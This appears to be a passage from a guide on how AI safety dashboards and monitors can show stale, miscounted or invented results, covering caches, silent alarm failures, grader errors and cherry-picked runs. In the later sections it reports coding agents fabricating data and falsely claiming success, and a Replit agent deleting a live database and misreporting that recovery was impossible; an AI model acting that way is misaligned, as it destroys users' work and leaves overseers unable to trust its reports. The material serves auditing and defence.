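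A scheduled job then combines the saved scores, perhaps every night. This saves repeating the calculation for each visitor, but a job can finish successfully every night for a month without receiving any new results. It can also skip steps. In Prefect, a tool for running such jobs, if a step has an unexpired stored result, Prefect returns that result instead of running the step and marks the step "Cached", which an auditor can look for in the job's history. The reporting tool Omni reuses the results of database queries for six hours by default, so its charts can be hours behind even if the job has just finished. A simple check for any scheduled job is to log how many new answers it processed, because a job that processed none produced no new evidence.

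A static build turns the combined scores into a finished page that the server can send to everyone. This is fast and takes little computing, but readers can easily mistake the build date for the date of the evidence, as on the invented tile. Readers can check for this by comparing the test times in two successive builds. If the times are the same, the newer build contains no newer evidence.

### Web caches and browsers

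The finished page may pass through more caches on its way to the reader. A web cache stores copies of pages between the publisher's server and the reader, and browsers have their own caches. Caches make pages load faster and reduce the server's work. *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), an internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets the rules for them.

Under these rules, the server can send a page with a setting such as max-age=3600, which makes a stored copy stale after 3,600 seconds, or one hour. A cache that passes on a stored copy without checking it with the server adds a line called Age, which gives the copy's estimated age in seconds. The line doesn't appear on the page, but a browser's developer tools show it. Age includes time spent in every cache along the way, so two caches in a row that follow the rules don't turn a one-hour limit into two hours.

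Age measures the time since the publisher's server produced the page or last confirmed it. When a copy expires, the cache can check with the server whether the page has changed. If it hasn't, the cache keeps the copy and Age restarts from zero. Someone who opens the invented tile on 12 April might therefore receive a copy with an Age of 30 seconds, even though the page is 2 days old and the evidence is 41 days old. A missing Age line doesn't prove that the page came straight from the server.

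If the server sets no limit, a cache may apply its own. A typical limit is 10% of the time since the page last changed, so a page that last changed 100 days ago can stay in a cache for 10 days without a check. This is reasonable for an old essay, but if a dashboard's publisher corrects a serious error on day 100, some readers could still see the error until day 110.

*HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) defines two further settings that let a cache use a page that is already stale. The first, stale-while-revalidate, lets the cache send the old copy at once while it fetches a new one in the background. With max-age=600 and stale-while-revalidate=30, a copy is fresh for ten minutes and usable for another 30 seconds. If stale-while-revalidate were set to a whole day, the first visitor each morning could see yesterday's page while the cache fetched today's for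 later visitors.

The second setting, stale-if-error, lets the cache send the old copy when the server fails. Nottingham gives the example of max-age=600 with stale-if-error=1200. If the server returns an error after 900 seconds, the reader still gets the earlier page with a success code. The cache doesn't have to pass on the error until 1,800 seconds have passed. This keeps a website available during a short outage, but on a safety dashboard it can hide the outage. In 2010 a stale copy was also supposed to carry a warning. Fielding and colleagues have since dropped the warning from the standard because caches seldom added it, which leaves Age as the main sign that a copy is stale.

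A publisher who would rather show an error than an old status can use the `must-revalidate` setting. A cache whose copy has expired must then return an error if it can't reach the server.

These settings don't control what is already on the reader's screen. A browser tab opened on Monday can still show Monday's page on Thursday, and the back button can bring up an expired copy. Reloading usually fixes both. A reader can check for a web cache by opening the page on a second device on a different network and comparing the test dates as well as the scores.

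### A worst case of 15 days and 1 hour

The delays from these layers add up. Suppose a publisher tests a model every week, stores the model's answers for seven days, rebuilds the page daily and lets web caches keep it for an hour. These are ordinary settings. A reader who knew only about the weekly test would expect the evidence to be at most a week old.

| Layer | Setting | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
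| Answer cache | Answers expire after 7 days | 7 days |
| Test | Runs every 7 days | 7 days |
| Page build | Runs every day | 1 day |
| Web cache | Keeps a copy for 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | | 15 days and 1 hour |

In the worst case, the model answers every question on day 0. On day 7 the test runs again a few minutes before the answers expire, so the software reuses them all. On day 14 the answers have expired and the model gives new ones, but the results arrive just after that day's page build. The next build is on day 15, and a web cache that fetched the page just before this build shows the old version for another hour. The reader then sees answers from day 0, and any time the test takes to run adds to their age. If the page displays the date of the last test run, it will show day 7, which makes the evidence look eight days old instead of fifteen.

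The formulas give the same answer. The model actually produces new answers only every 14 days, so T is 14 days, and D is at most 25 hours. The peak age is 15 days and 1 hour, and the average age is at most 8 days and 1 hour.

The quickest improvement is to turn off the answer cache for scheduled tests, which cuts the worst case to 8 days and 1 hour. Running the test daily but keeping the cache is less effective, with a worst case of 9 days and 1 hour. A publisher that did this could truthfully advertise daily testing while showing older evidence than a competitor that tests weekly without a cache. Shortening the web cache from an hour to a minute reduces the worst case by 59 minutes.

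### No alarm and no data

Besides old numbers that look new, people reading an internal monitoring screen often have to interpret the absence of an alarm. It can mean that the monitor checked the system and found nothing above the limit, or that the monitor has stopped checking. The screen can be green in both cases, but only the first is evidence of safety.

If the dashboard shows how many conversations the monitor checked, readers can tell a count of zero from missing data. "0 of 12,400 conversations flagged" is a result, while "0 of 0" means there is no data. Readers find missing results hard to interpret even on a page that tries to show them. In the survey by Emmerson and colleagues, only 12 of the 21 participants rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 on the question about missing data.

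The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what can happen when staff assume that no alarms means no problems. Fifty million people lost power in eight US states and parts of Canada, according to CBS News' *Anatomy Of A Blackout*. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces the start of the blackout to the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy, where the control room's alarm software failed without anyone noticing.

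| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three high-voltage lines fails |
| 15:08 | IT staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line fails |
| 15:41 | The third line fails |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working |
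| 16:06 | The loss of another line sets off the wider collapse |

The alarm program had stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the program moved to the backup still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The servers automatically paged the IT staff, who didn't tell the control room. After the restart, the IT staff confirmed that all the expected programs were running but didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

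The IT staff first heard about the alarm problem 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. The task force found that nobody in the control room understood for over an hour that the computer systems weren't working properly. One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the operator may have written it later.

The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have searched their screens by hand if they had known that the alarms had failed. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

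The control room also had paper charts where pens drew the state of the grid. When both servers were down, the paper kept moving and the pens repeated the last valid measurement, so each chart showed a flat line. The task force found no sign that any operator noticed. A dashboard that repeats its last value after the data stops will also show a flat line.

A similar failure occurred at MISO, the organisation that oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid. One of its main tools normally assessed the grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic schedule to fix a fault, ran the tool by hand, got a good result at 13:00 and went to lunch without switching the schedule back on. When staff discovered this at about 14:40, the 13:00 result was still MISO's latest correct one, and it was about 100 minutes old.

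The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. The three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, and the task force also blames FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system. But 61 minutes passed between the first line failure and the start of the collapse, and working alarms would have given the operators much of that time to act. By 16:13 the collapse was "essentially complete", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls*.

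### Heartbeats and missing series

FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that its alarm system had failed. The technical report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* adds that no regular diagnostic checked the alarm program. Even if the IT staff had passed on everything they knew, the failure would have gone unnoticed for at least 40 minutes, from 14:14 until the backup server failed at 14:54.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. A second program raises an alarm if the signal stops. If the monitor sends a heartbeat every minute and the second program allows three minutes of silence, staff will hear of a failure two to three minutes after it happens. A shorter limit would alert them sooner, but a single delayed heartbeat could set off a false alarm.

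The heartbeat has to test the function that people rely on. FirstEnergy's program was running at 15:08, so a signal that confirmed only that would have reassured staff. For a monitor that flags dangerous conversations with an AI system, a better heartbeat is a harmless test conversation that the monitor should always flag. A script can send one every hour, and another program can check that the alert reaches the staff screen. This checker should run on a separate machine because on the same server it could fail along with the monitor.

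Monitoring software can also make missing data visible. Prometheus, a widely used open-source program, collects measurements from other systems at regular intervals and stores each kind as a time series. According to Prometheus' *Querying basics*, if a system stops supplying a measurement, Prometheus marks the series as stale and returns no value for later times, so the line on the graph ends at the last real measurement. Robust Perception's *How should a monitoring system deal with metrics no longer being there?* explains that Prometheus has done this since version 2.0 by storing a special marker in the series.

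Prometheus can't record the marker for missing data while it is down. For any requested time, it uses the newest measurement from the previous five minutes by default, so a short outage doesn't show as a gap on a graph. Teja (2022), in *Why don't I see gaps in instance vectors*, reported no gap after shutting Prometheus down for less than five minutes, but a gap after a longer shutdown.

A gap on a graph doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. If a rule triggers an alarm when more than 2% of answers are harmful, it won't trigger when the series is missing, because there is no value to compare with 2%. The operator needs a second rule that triggers an alarm when there is no value.

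Even with both rules, Prometheus can fail to flag an old safety result. Suppose a small program reads a score from a file that the test software wrote in March, and supplies it whenever Prometheus requests it. Prometheus receives a value every time, so it never marks the series as stale, and the line on the graph continues to the present minute. The program should also supply the time of the test as a second series. A rule can then calculate the result's age, t − u(t), and trigger an alert when it is too high.

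### When to reuse a stored result

Stored answers are the right choice when the question is about the past. Someone who wants to reproduce a published score should start from the original answers, since new ones would differ by chance even if the model hadn't changed. UK AISI recommends the cache for work on a grader, because constant answers make it easier to see the effect of changing the grader. Hugging Face's *Caching System*, which describes the cache in the test framework Lighteval, recommends it for comparing several measures on the same outputs. Reusing answers also saves money after a crash, because the software only has to ask the questions the model hadn't yet answered.

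Tests of how the system behaves now, such as scheduled safety tests, checks after an update and drift tests, need new answers rather than stored ones. It is safest to turn the cache off for them explicitly, whatever the framework's default.

A page that shows a reused result should give the dates the answers were collected, the model version that produced them and the share that was reused. For the invented tile, if the developer rescored the March answers with the revised grader, an accurate label would be "Answers collected 2 March from the version before the 20 March update; rescored 1 April; no new answers since." If a run mixes old and new answers, the label could be "200 answers, collected 2 to 9 March; 150 reused from an earlier run."

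A cached page needs no label while the copy is within its normal age limit, as long as the page shows the test date. If the server is down and readers are getting a saved copy, the page needs a notice such as "Saved copy from 10:00; current status unavailable", and a status tile should not be green until the data returns.

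## Check how the score was produced

Suppose the developer of the invented tile rescores the March answers with the grader it revised on 1 April. The old grader flagged 3 of the 200 answers as harmful and the revised one flags 7, so the rate on the tile rises from 1.5% to 3.5%. The answers are the same, but a reader who remembers the old figure will probably conclude that the system has become twice as dangerous.

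The grader is one part of the software that produces a score. Other code sends the questions, decides when a run is ready for grading, logs what happened, replays saved runs and adds up the costs. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, treats this software as a measuring instrument. Developers release new versions of it every few weeks, while a public leaderboard keeps its old rows, so one column can mix scores from several versions.

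Two results for the same benchmark can also come from different implementations of it. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks adapted for the Inspect framework, includes the banking part of the agent benchmark τ²-bench. According to its documentation, the results are not directly comparable with those on the official leaderboard, because the model gets a different set-up for looking up documents.

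### Whether 3 or 7 is closer to the truth

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some harmful answers, and it flags some harmless ones. If the developer knows how often each happens, it can correct the displayed rate:

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers the grader flags, q₁ is the share of harmful answers it flags, and q₀ is the share of harmless answers it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ from a separate set of labelled answers, applying this correction, and reporting a confidence interval with the result.

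Suppose, for illustration, that the tile's old grader catches 40% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. The tile's 1.5% then corresponds to a true rate of 3.75%. If the grader also flags 1% of harmless answers, the true rate is only about 1.3%. The revised grader may be no better. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, it would produce about four false flags in 200 answers, enough to explain the whole difference between 3 and 7. The developer can't tell which grader is more accurate until people read the answers.

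A displayed rate of 0% is even harder to interpret, because a grader that never recognises some kind of harm reports zero however common that harm is. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a grader for AI agents that handle transactions, a reader who sees only a zero needs independent human labels to put an upper limit on the true rate.

Those labels have to cover answers from the system on the dashboard, because a grader that works on one model's answers may fail on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety graders on sets of answers that were half harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On plain harmful requests, the grader from the HarmBench benchmark was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and up to 58% of the time on a Gemma model's. Such differences can affect rankings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026)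 describes published cases in which switching graders reversed which of two models looked easier to attack.

If the grader is a model, its verdicts can also change from one day to the next. *QuantiBias* (2026), a test of whether compressing a model makes it more biased, had two model graders rescore 150 answers a day later. Gemini's labels shifted although the researchers had changed nothing. Claude kept its yes-or-no verdict on 95.3% of the answers, so about seven changed. Four new flags among the tile's 200 answers could therefore be ordinary variation, and the developer should run each version of a model grader at least twice before attributing the difference to the revision.

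### Runs that never reached the grader

Liu audited two public leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, using their published files and without running any agents. Both measure how well agents complete tasks, not how safe they are, but safety tests of agents rely on the same kinds of software. The errors on HAL probably weren't due to carelessness, since *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) presents its shared test software as a way to eliminate common implementation bugs.

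In HAL's TAU-bench Airline test, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in each of two scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The Tool-Calling scaffold was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist scaffold is meant to handle any task. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the booking database, Generalist trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points, seemingly because of its general-purpose design.

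The benchmark grades an episode only if the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without getting the signal. The grader then never ran, and the software stored a zero, as it would for a failure. The benchmark graded 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's. Liu graded the rest by replaying the agent's logged actions under the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap closed.

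The corrected figure also has limits. Most of the gain comes from tasks where the agent only has to look something up, and the rule passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That smaller gain was real, because the agent had made the required change in each of the 23 newly passed episodes. The rule itself also has faults, and HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or description.

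An ungraded run made Generalist look worse, but one in a test for harm could make a system look safer. If the old grader had scored only 100 of the tile's 200 answers and the software had stored the rest as harmless, the tile would still show 3 in 200, or 1.5%, even though the rate among the graded answers was 3%.

Refusals and failed requests cause the same problem. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audio models can tell from a voice that the speaker is a child. On six-second clips of children aged about 8 to 11, GPT-4o's audio model wrongly placed the speaker over 13 in 42.5% of its valid answers. Many requests produced no valid answer. The error rate across all requests is 14.7% if a product treats those speakers as children and 80.1% if it treats them as adults. OpenAI's successor model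 refused every over-13 question, so its error rate was either 0% or 100%, depending on the same choice, and neither figure shows whether it can recognise a child.

### The motionless robot

VLA-Arena is a public leaderboard for models that control simulated robots from images and instructions. It gives each model a safety cost, and a lower cost is supposed to mean a safer model. For example, making an object fall adds 10 units to the cost.

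In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) tested the grading code by keeping the robot still, so nothing should have fallen. But the older version of the grader reported a fall in 1,352 of 1,560 trials with teapots and in all 1,950 trials with objects from another group of tasks.

The grader detected falls by comparing an object's position with a stored starting position, which was wrong. In the group of tasks with 1,950 false reports, the stored position was about 7 cm too high, so every object seemed to drop as it settled. For the teapots, the grader stored the angle from a random placement that the test then overwrote.

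The older grader charged for falls only if the robot completed its task. The bug therefore penalised success, and a model that completed more tasks looked more dangerous. Jiang showed the effect by scoring the same recorded runs of two models, π₀ and SmolVLA, with both versions of the grader:

| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 500 | 600 |
| Tasks completed | 89.4% | 36% |
| Average safety cost, older grader | 6.4 | 3.9 |
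| Average safety cost, newer grader | 1.1 | 15.3 |

SmolVLA looks safer under the older grader and π₀ looks much safer under the newer one, although both graders scored the same robot movements. Without the penalty for falls, the older grader scores the two models almost the same.

Jiang then used the published numbers to infer which grader had scored the leaderboard. In one group of tasks, a quirk of the older code makes the safety cost exactly ten times the success rate. Of the 30 entries, 26 fit this pattern. This makes their safety costs hard to trust, because every known version of the older code contains the faulty check, though it doesn't prove that the older code produced them. The programmers who replaced that code labelled the change a "non-breaking" bug fix, and people who install the benchmark as a package still get the older grader.

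The newer grader recorded no falls in 5,720 trials with the motionless robot, but Jiang still does not treat it as a validated measure of safety. The wrong starting positions remain in the code, and the new check is unaffected by them only because it measures how far an object tilts. Failed runs also tend to have higher costs, because the grader adds cost for each step in which the gripper touches an obstacle, and failed runs last about three times as long as successful ones. Both models had almost the same cost when they completed a task, so nearly all of the difference in their costs comes from failed runs.

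Some of that penalty reflects real contact, since an obstacle did move or tip in 79% of the SmolVLA runs that only the newer grader penalised for contact. But nobody has shown that the total penalty matches what people would call dangerous. Jiang tried to compare the grader's verdicts with independent judgements, but the main result was inconclusive. The judges were also two copies of the same AI model, so even a clear result would not have shown whether people agree with the grader.

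### Damaged inputs and misleading logs

A grader can work correctly and still produce a meaningless score if the model never received the test. When Stewart and colleagues first sent recordings of children to Gemini, a fault in Google's client library encoded the audio twice, so the model received an unreadable string, and no warning or error appeared. The model still gave confident age estimates for 70 of 84 clips and described the resonant pitch of mature adult voices. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years, while the children's average age was 7.4.

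The researchers spent months looking for the cause. They matched the quality of the recordings and added and removed background noise, but every experiment sent its audio through the same faulty library. They found the fault by capturing the data on its way to the model. The data was four-thirds of the correct size, which is what one extra round of this encoding would produce. With a newer version of the library, the age estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

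Logs can also list actions the agent didn't take. To find the correct outcome of an airline task, TAU-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the environment the agent used, and the environment adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but its list showed the entire reference solution. If a safety test kept records this way, an auditor searching them for dangerous actions could blame the agent for something the grader did.

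HAL's costs were wrong for a similar reason. Its software logged some model calls twice, once for an outer layer of code and once for the call inside it, and added both. This exactly doubled the cost in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked, while 46 runs had the correct cost. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but the true figure is $74.99. Because the error did not affect all runs equally, it made some agents look like worse value compared with others.

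Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. The maintainers responded quickly, and by 7 October they had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. The notes explain that the overstated costs are not uniform, that the Generalist results are a lower bound and that the action lists contain the grader's steps. The numbers had not changed by 3 November. Anyone who downloaded the files or copied a score before October has the wrong figure and no note, so it also matters how a page presents its corrections.

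### Re-scoring old answers

Re-scoring saved answers with the current grader can make old and new results comparable, but it can also introduce errors. τ²-bench has a command for this, which has to determine whether the agent in a saved run worked alone or with a simulated customer. It did so by checking for one agent name. Four saved files from the telecom tasks used a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, and the replayed steps that needed those tools failed. The command printed warnings about individual steps but did not stop, and it reported scores 59 to 82 points lower, with one falling from 0.99 to 0.17.

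A correct re-score can change a ranking too. τ²-bench fixed the grading of its banking tasks, warned that scores from before and after the fix were not comparable, and published both sets. The fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. τ²-bench also changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks, but without such a warning. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 results flipped, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed places.

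Developers who use a model as a grader often replace it when a newer version comes out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one.

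These changes need different remedies. If the scores have only moved up or down together, as they mostly did for Qwen, the developer can adjust the scale. If the order has changed, as with Gemma, adjusting the old scores cannot fix it, so the developer has to re-score the old answers or keep the old grader. Developers should not use a grader like the newer Mistral for that task. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 scoring calls, on items of known quality, to find out which case applies. They set the test's thresholds after seeing some of their data and did not test graders of harmful answers, so the idea is more useful to a safety dashboard than its exact numbers.

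The grader behind an internal monitoring screen may change while new conversations are arriving. If the score then falls, staff can't tell whether the system got worse or the grader got stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current grader re-score a fixed set of "anchor" answers, which people have already labelled, at regular intervals. The anchors don't change with the system, so only a change in the grader can shift their scores.

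Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader partway through a stream of 1,200 items. With 200 anchors and one re-score for every five items, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. Using too few anchors can give misleading results. In a trial with an artificially harsh grader, 50 anchors and one re-score for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

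### Checks for a displayed score

A reader or auditor can ask the publisher for five things:

1. **The grader's version.** For code, this means the exact release. For a model, it means the dated model name, the rubric and the settings, ideally in a signed record. Scores from different versions don't belong in one ranking unless someone has shown that they are comparable.
2. **The graded fraction.** "7 of 200 harmful, 200 graded, no errors" is enough for the tile. If some answers are missing, the publisher should also state how it counted them.
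3. **A do-nothing baseline.** For a chat model, the developer can give the grader a set of blank answers and plain refusals, none of which it should flag as harmful. It should add some plainly harmful answers, because a broken grader that flags nothing would pass the first part.
4. **The raw logs.** An auditor can pick twenty runs at random and check that the input reached the model intact, that the recorded actions were the agent's own and that the score follows from the grading rule.
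5. **A comparison of old and new scores after any re-scoring.** It should show which results changed as well as the new total. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark for agents, did this when it corrected 28 of its tasks and published a chart of how their pass rates changed.

For the tile, the comparison could look like this:

| | Revised grader: harmful | Revised grader: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader: harmful | 3 | 0 |
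| Old grader: harmless | 4 | 193 |

The table shows that the revised grader flagged the same three answers as the original grader and four more, which leaves those four for people to read. The totals of 3 and 7 would be the same if the revised grader had passed those three and flagged seven others, which would be a much bigger disagreement. If the four additional answers are all harmful, the old rate of 1.5% was too low. Even then, 3.5% describes only the version that the developer replaced on 20 March. To find out whether that update made the system safer or more dangerous, the developer has to collect answers from the new version and score both sets with the same grader.

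## Separate live results from demonstration, placeholder and selected data

The March test behind the invented tile did take place. But a green tile showing 3 harmful answers in 200 would look exactly the same if nobody had run a test, or if the developer had run ten tests and hidden the nine worst. The same figure can reach a page in any of these ways:

- A designer put it there to show what a tile looks like, under a clear label such as "Sample data".
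- A designer typed it in while building the page, and nobody removed it at launch.
- The page normally fetches real results, but its code shows a stored or invented figure when a request fails.
- The figure is a real result, and the publisher chose it because it looks good.

Sample data misleads nobody while its label stays attached. Leftover samples and substituted figures have no provenance, so asking for the test record should expose them. A selected result is harder to catch because its record can give the correct model version, date and grader without showing that the result was chosen from, say, ten runs.

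### Labelled samples and leftover ones

Teams have good reasons to use invented data. They have to design a page before there are results to put on it, and staff need to practise responding to a red status without waiting for a real failure. Invented data also makes some experiments possible. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested a monitoring method on 120 synthetic bundles of audit documents with planted errors, because the researchers needed to know where the errors were and could not have experimented on clients' real financial documents. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test for agents that watch websites and wait for something to happen, uses copies of sites filled with synthetic content, so researchers can replay events on a fixed schedule without burdening a live site with test traffic.

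The label marking sample data should be on the tile itself, because a banner at the top of the page can be lost when someone crops a screenshot. An obviously fictional model name also helps. It is safest to keep sample values in a separate file or database that the live page cannot read, so they can't appear there if someone forgets to delete them.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI safety dashboard presenting sample values as real results. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because plausible sample values look like real results, few outsiders can compare a dashboard with its test logs, and companies rarely publish faults in their internal dashboards. The documented cases come from related kinds of software.

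### When a failed request produces a number

The following code loads the invented tile. It is pseudocode, but real pages can contain much the same thing:

```
SAMPLE = { harmful: 3, tested: 200, status: "green" }

function load_tile():
    try:
        return fetch_latest_result()
    if the request fails:
        return SAMPLE
```

The results server may not exist yet while the designer is building the page, so every request fails and the tile shows the sample, as the designer intends. After launch, the requests succeed and the tile shows real results. But if the page's password for the results database expires months later, the tile goes back to the sample, a green 3 in 200, and no error appears. If the last real result was 9 in 200, the outage looks like an improvement in safety.

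The safe version has no sample to fall back on:

```
function load_tile():
    try:
        result = fetch_latest_result()
    if the request fails:
        record_error()
        return NO_DATA
    if result.tested is missing or zero:
        return NO_DATA
    return result
```

NO_DATA should produce a grey tile with the words "no data" and the time of the last successful request. Programmers sometimes replace a missing count with zero to stop the page from crashing, but on a tile that counts harmful answers, this makes missing data look like the best possible score.

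The second check is necessary because a request can succeed without returning the right data. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to commercial data services from 27 vendors. When a service's machine-readable specification defined the permitted values, all 111 bad requests produced an error. When only a written description mentioned them, 44 of 61 bad requests returned a success code with an empty or wrong result. One people-search service found 160,884 records both when the company size was in the wrong format and when the request omitted it, so the service had evidently ignored the filter.

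A dashboard that requests results for one model version could receive results for every version if the server ignores the version filter. The developer can check by repeating the request without the filter. If the database holds several versions and the total doesn't change, the server is ignoring the filter.

In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents in four AI agent systems their group built for climate and earth science. In one, a software change broke the component that searches the scientific literature. The system logged each crash as an empty search result, so no alarm went off and users got answers that drew on no literature. In another, a hazard database returned "no disasters recorded" for a city prone to storm surges because of gaps in how it assigned events to places, and a lay reader could easily have taken that to mean the city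 was safe.

A fallback can also substitute real data about the wrong thing. One of the group's agents lost access to a high-resolution climate model and used a different configuration instead. It logged the switch correctly, but the comparison no longer meant the same thing. A dashboard that shows the previous model version's score when the current one is unavailable has the same fault, and its tile needs to show which version the score belongs to.

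*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes the closest documented case to a false green status, in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and 827 automatic checks. The program that summarised the checks counted failures but not crashes, so the summary read "all invariants hold" when many of the checks were not working. Another 67 checks passed for months without testing anything, because their code was in a field that the program didn't read. When the call to the language model failed for a weekly report, a script assembled leftover headings into something that resembled a review, and recorded that the model had written it.

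All the automatic indicators stayed green during these failures. Wu estimates that people reading the system's output caught about 70% of its silent failures. That figure comes from one small system with one human operator, so it may not apply elsewhere, but a large dashboard could easily contain the same programming mistakes.

### Coding agents that fill the gap

A coding agent can add invented data without being asked. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly. In three of the tasks the source data was missing, and all seven models generated data and delivered a report. One model output a message that it had loaded 2,400 rows from a file that contained only column headings. In tasks that required a real API call, six of the seven substituted a mock one.

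Some models disclosed that they had fabricated data. When Yang and colleagues changed the prompt to remove the pressure to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, though the models generated data as often as before. Someone who asks an agent to build a dashboard should therefore tell it that "no data" is an acceptable outcome, and still search the finished code for invented values.

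These tasks were designed to tempt the models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 real research tasks and describes invented results as rare. But in physics tasks, *PRBench* (2026) found that agents whose code had failed sometimes wrote correctly formatted files with made-up numbers, and that this was hard to detect from the files alone.

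In the best-known incident, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin also accused the agent of generating more than 4,000 fictional users, according to *AI goes rogue* (2025), a news report in the AI Incident Database. The agent told him he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). Replit attributed the agent's false statement to hallucination (SFist, 2025).

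Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. The figure of 4,000 comes from Lemkin. The incident did not involve a safety dashboard, but the same problem could affect one. If an agent puts fictional records into the database that a dashboard reads, every request succeeds and even the safe version of the code displays the fictional records.

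### A real figure for the wrong range

A genuine measurement can mislead if the publisher applies it too widely. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, little better than guessing if half the texts came from AI. According to the FTC, Workado claimed to have developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model only to classify academic writing.

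The FTC later gave final approval to an order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence". The case concerns the range of text for which Workado claimed 98% accuracy, and doesn't establish that the company invented the figure. A safety dashboard can have the same problem. If a developer tests a model only on English requests and labels the tile "harmful answers: 1.5%", readers will assume that the figure covers every language the product supports.

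### The lowest of ten results

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to 5% of prompts. The developer tests it ten times, each time on 200 new prompts from the same pool, and publishes only the lowest rate. The system doesn't change between runs, so any differences in the measured rates are due to chance.

A single run produces 10 harmful answers on average. For a true rate p and n prompts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

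√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.0154

or 1.54 percentage points. If the measured rates roughly follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. (It is a coincidence that both numbers are 1.54.) The developer can therefore expect to display

5% − 1.54 × 1.54% ≈ 2.6%

This makes the system look about twice as safe as it is, even though the displayed run is real and its arithmetic is correct. The normal approximation slightly exaggerates the effect, and an exact binomial calculation gives 2.8%.

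A system with a true rate of 5% could even produce the invented tile's 1.5%. It has about a 0.9% chance of giving three or fewer harmful answers in a single run of 200, and about an 8.7% chance of doing so in at least one of ten runs.

By the normal approximation, the expected lowest result is 4.1% with two runs and 3.2% with five. Chance affects larger tests less, so with 2,000 prompts in each run, the lowest of ten results would average about 4.25%. The developer in the example has 2,000 answers in total and could combine them, which gives an estimate centred on 5% with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

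Developers often test ten versions of a model and release the best, which is sensible. That version's score reflects both real improvement and luck. To separate them, the developer has to test that version again on new prompts and publish the second result.

### LMArena and Llama 4

The most thoroughly argued case of selection concerns Arena, a leaderboard for general quality that was known in 2025 as LMArena and before that as Chatbot Arena. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes.

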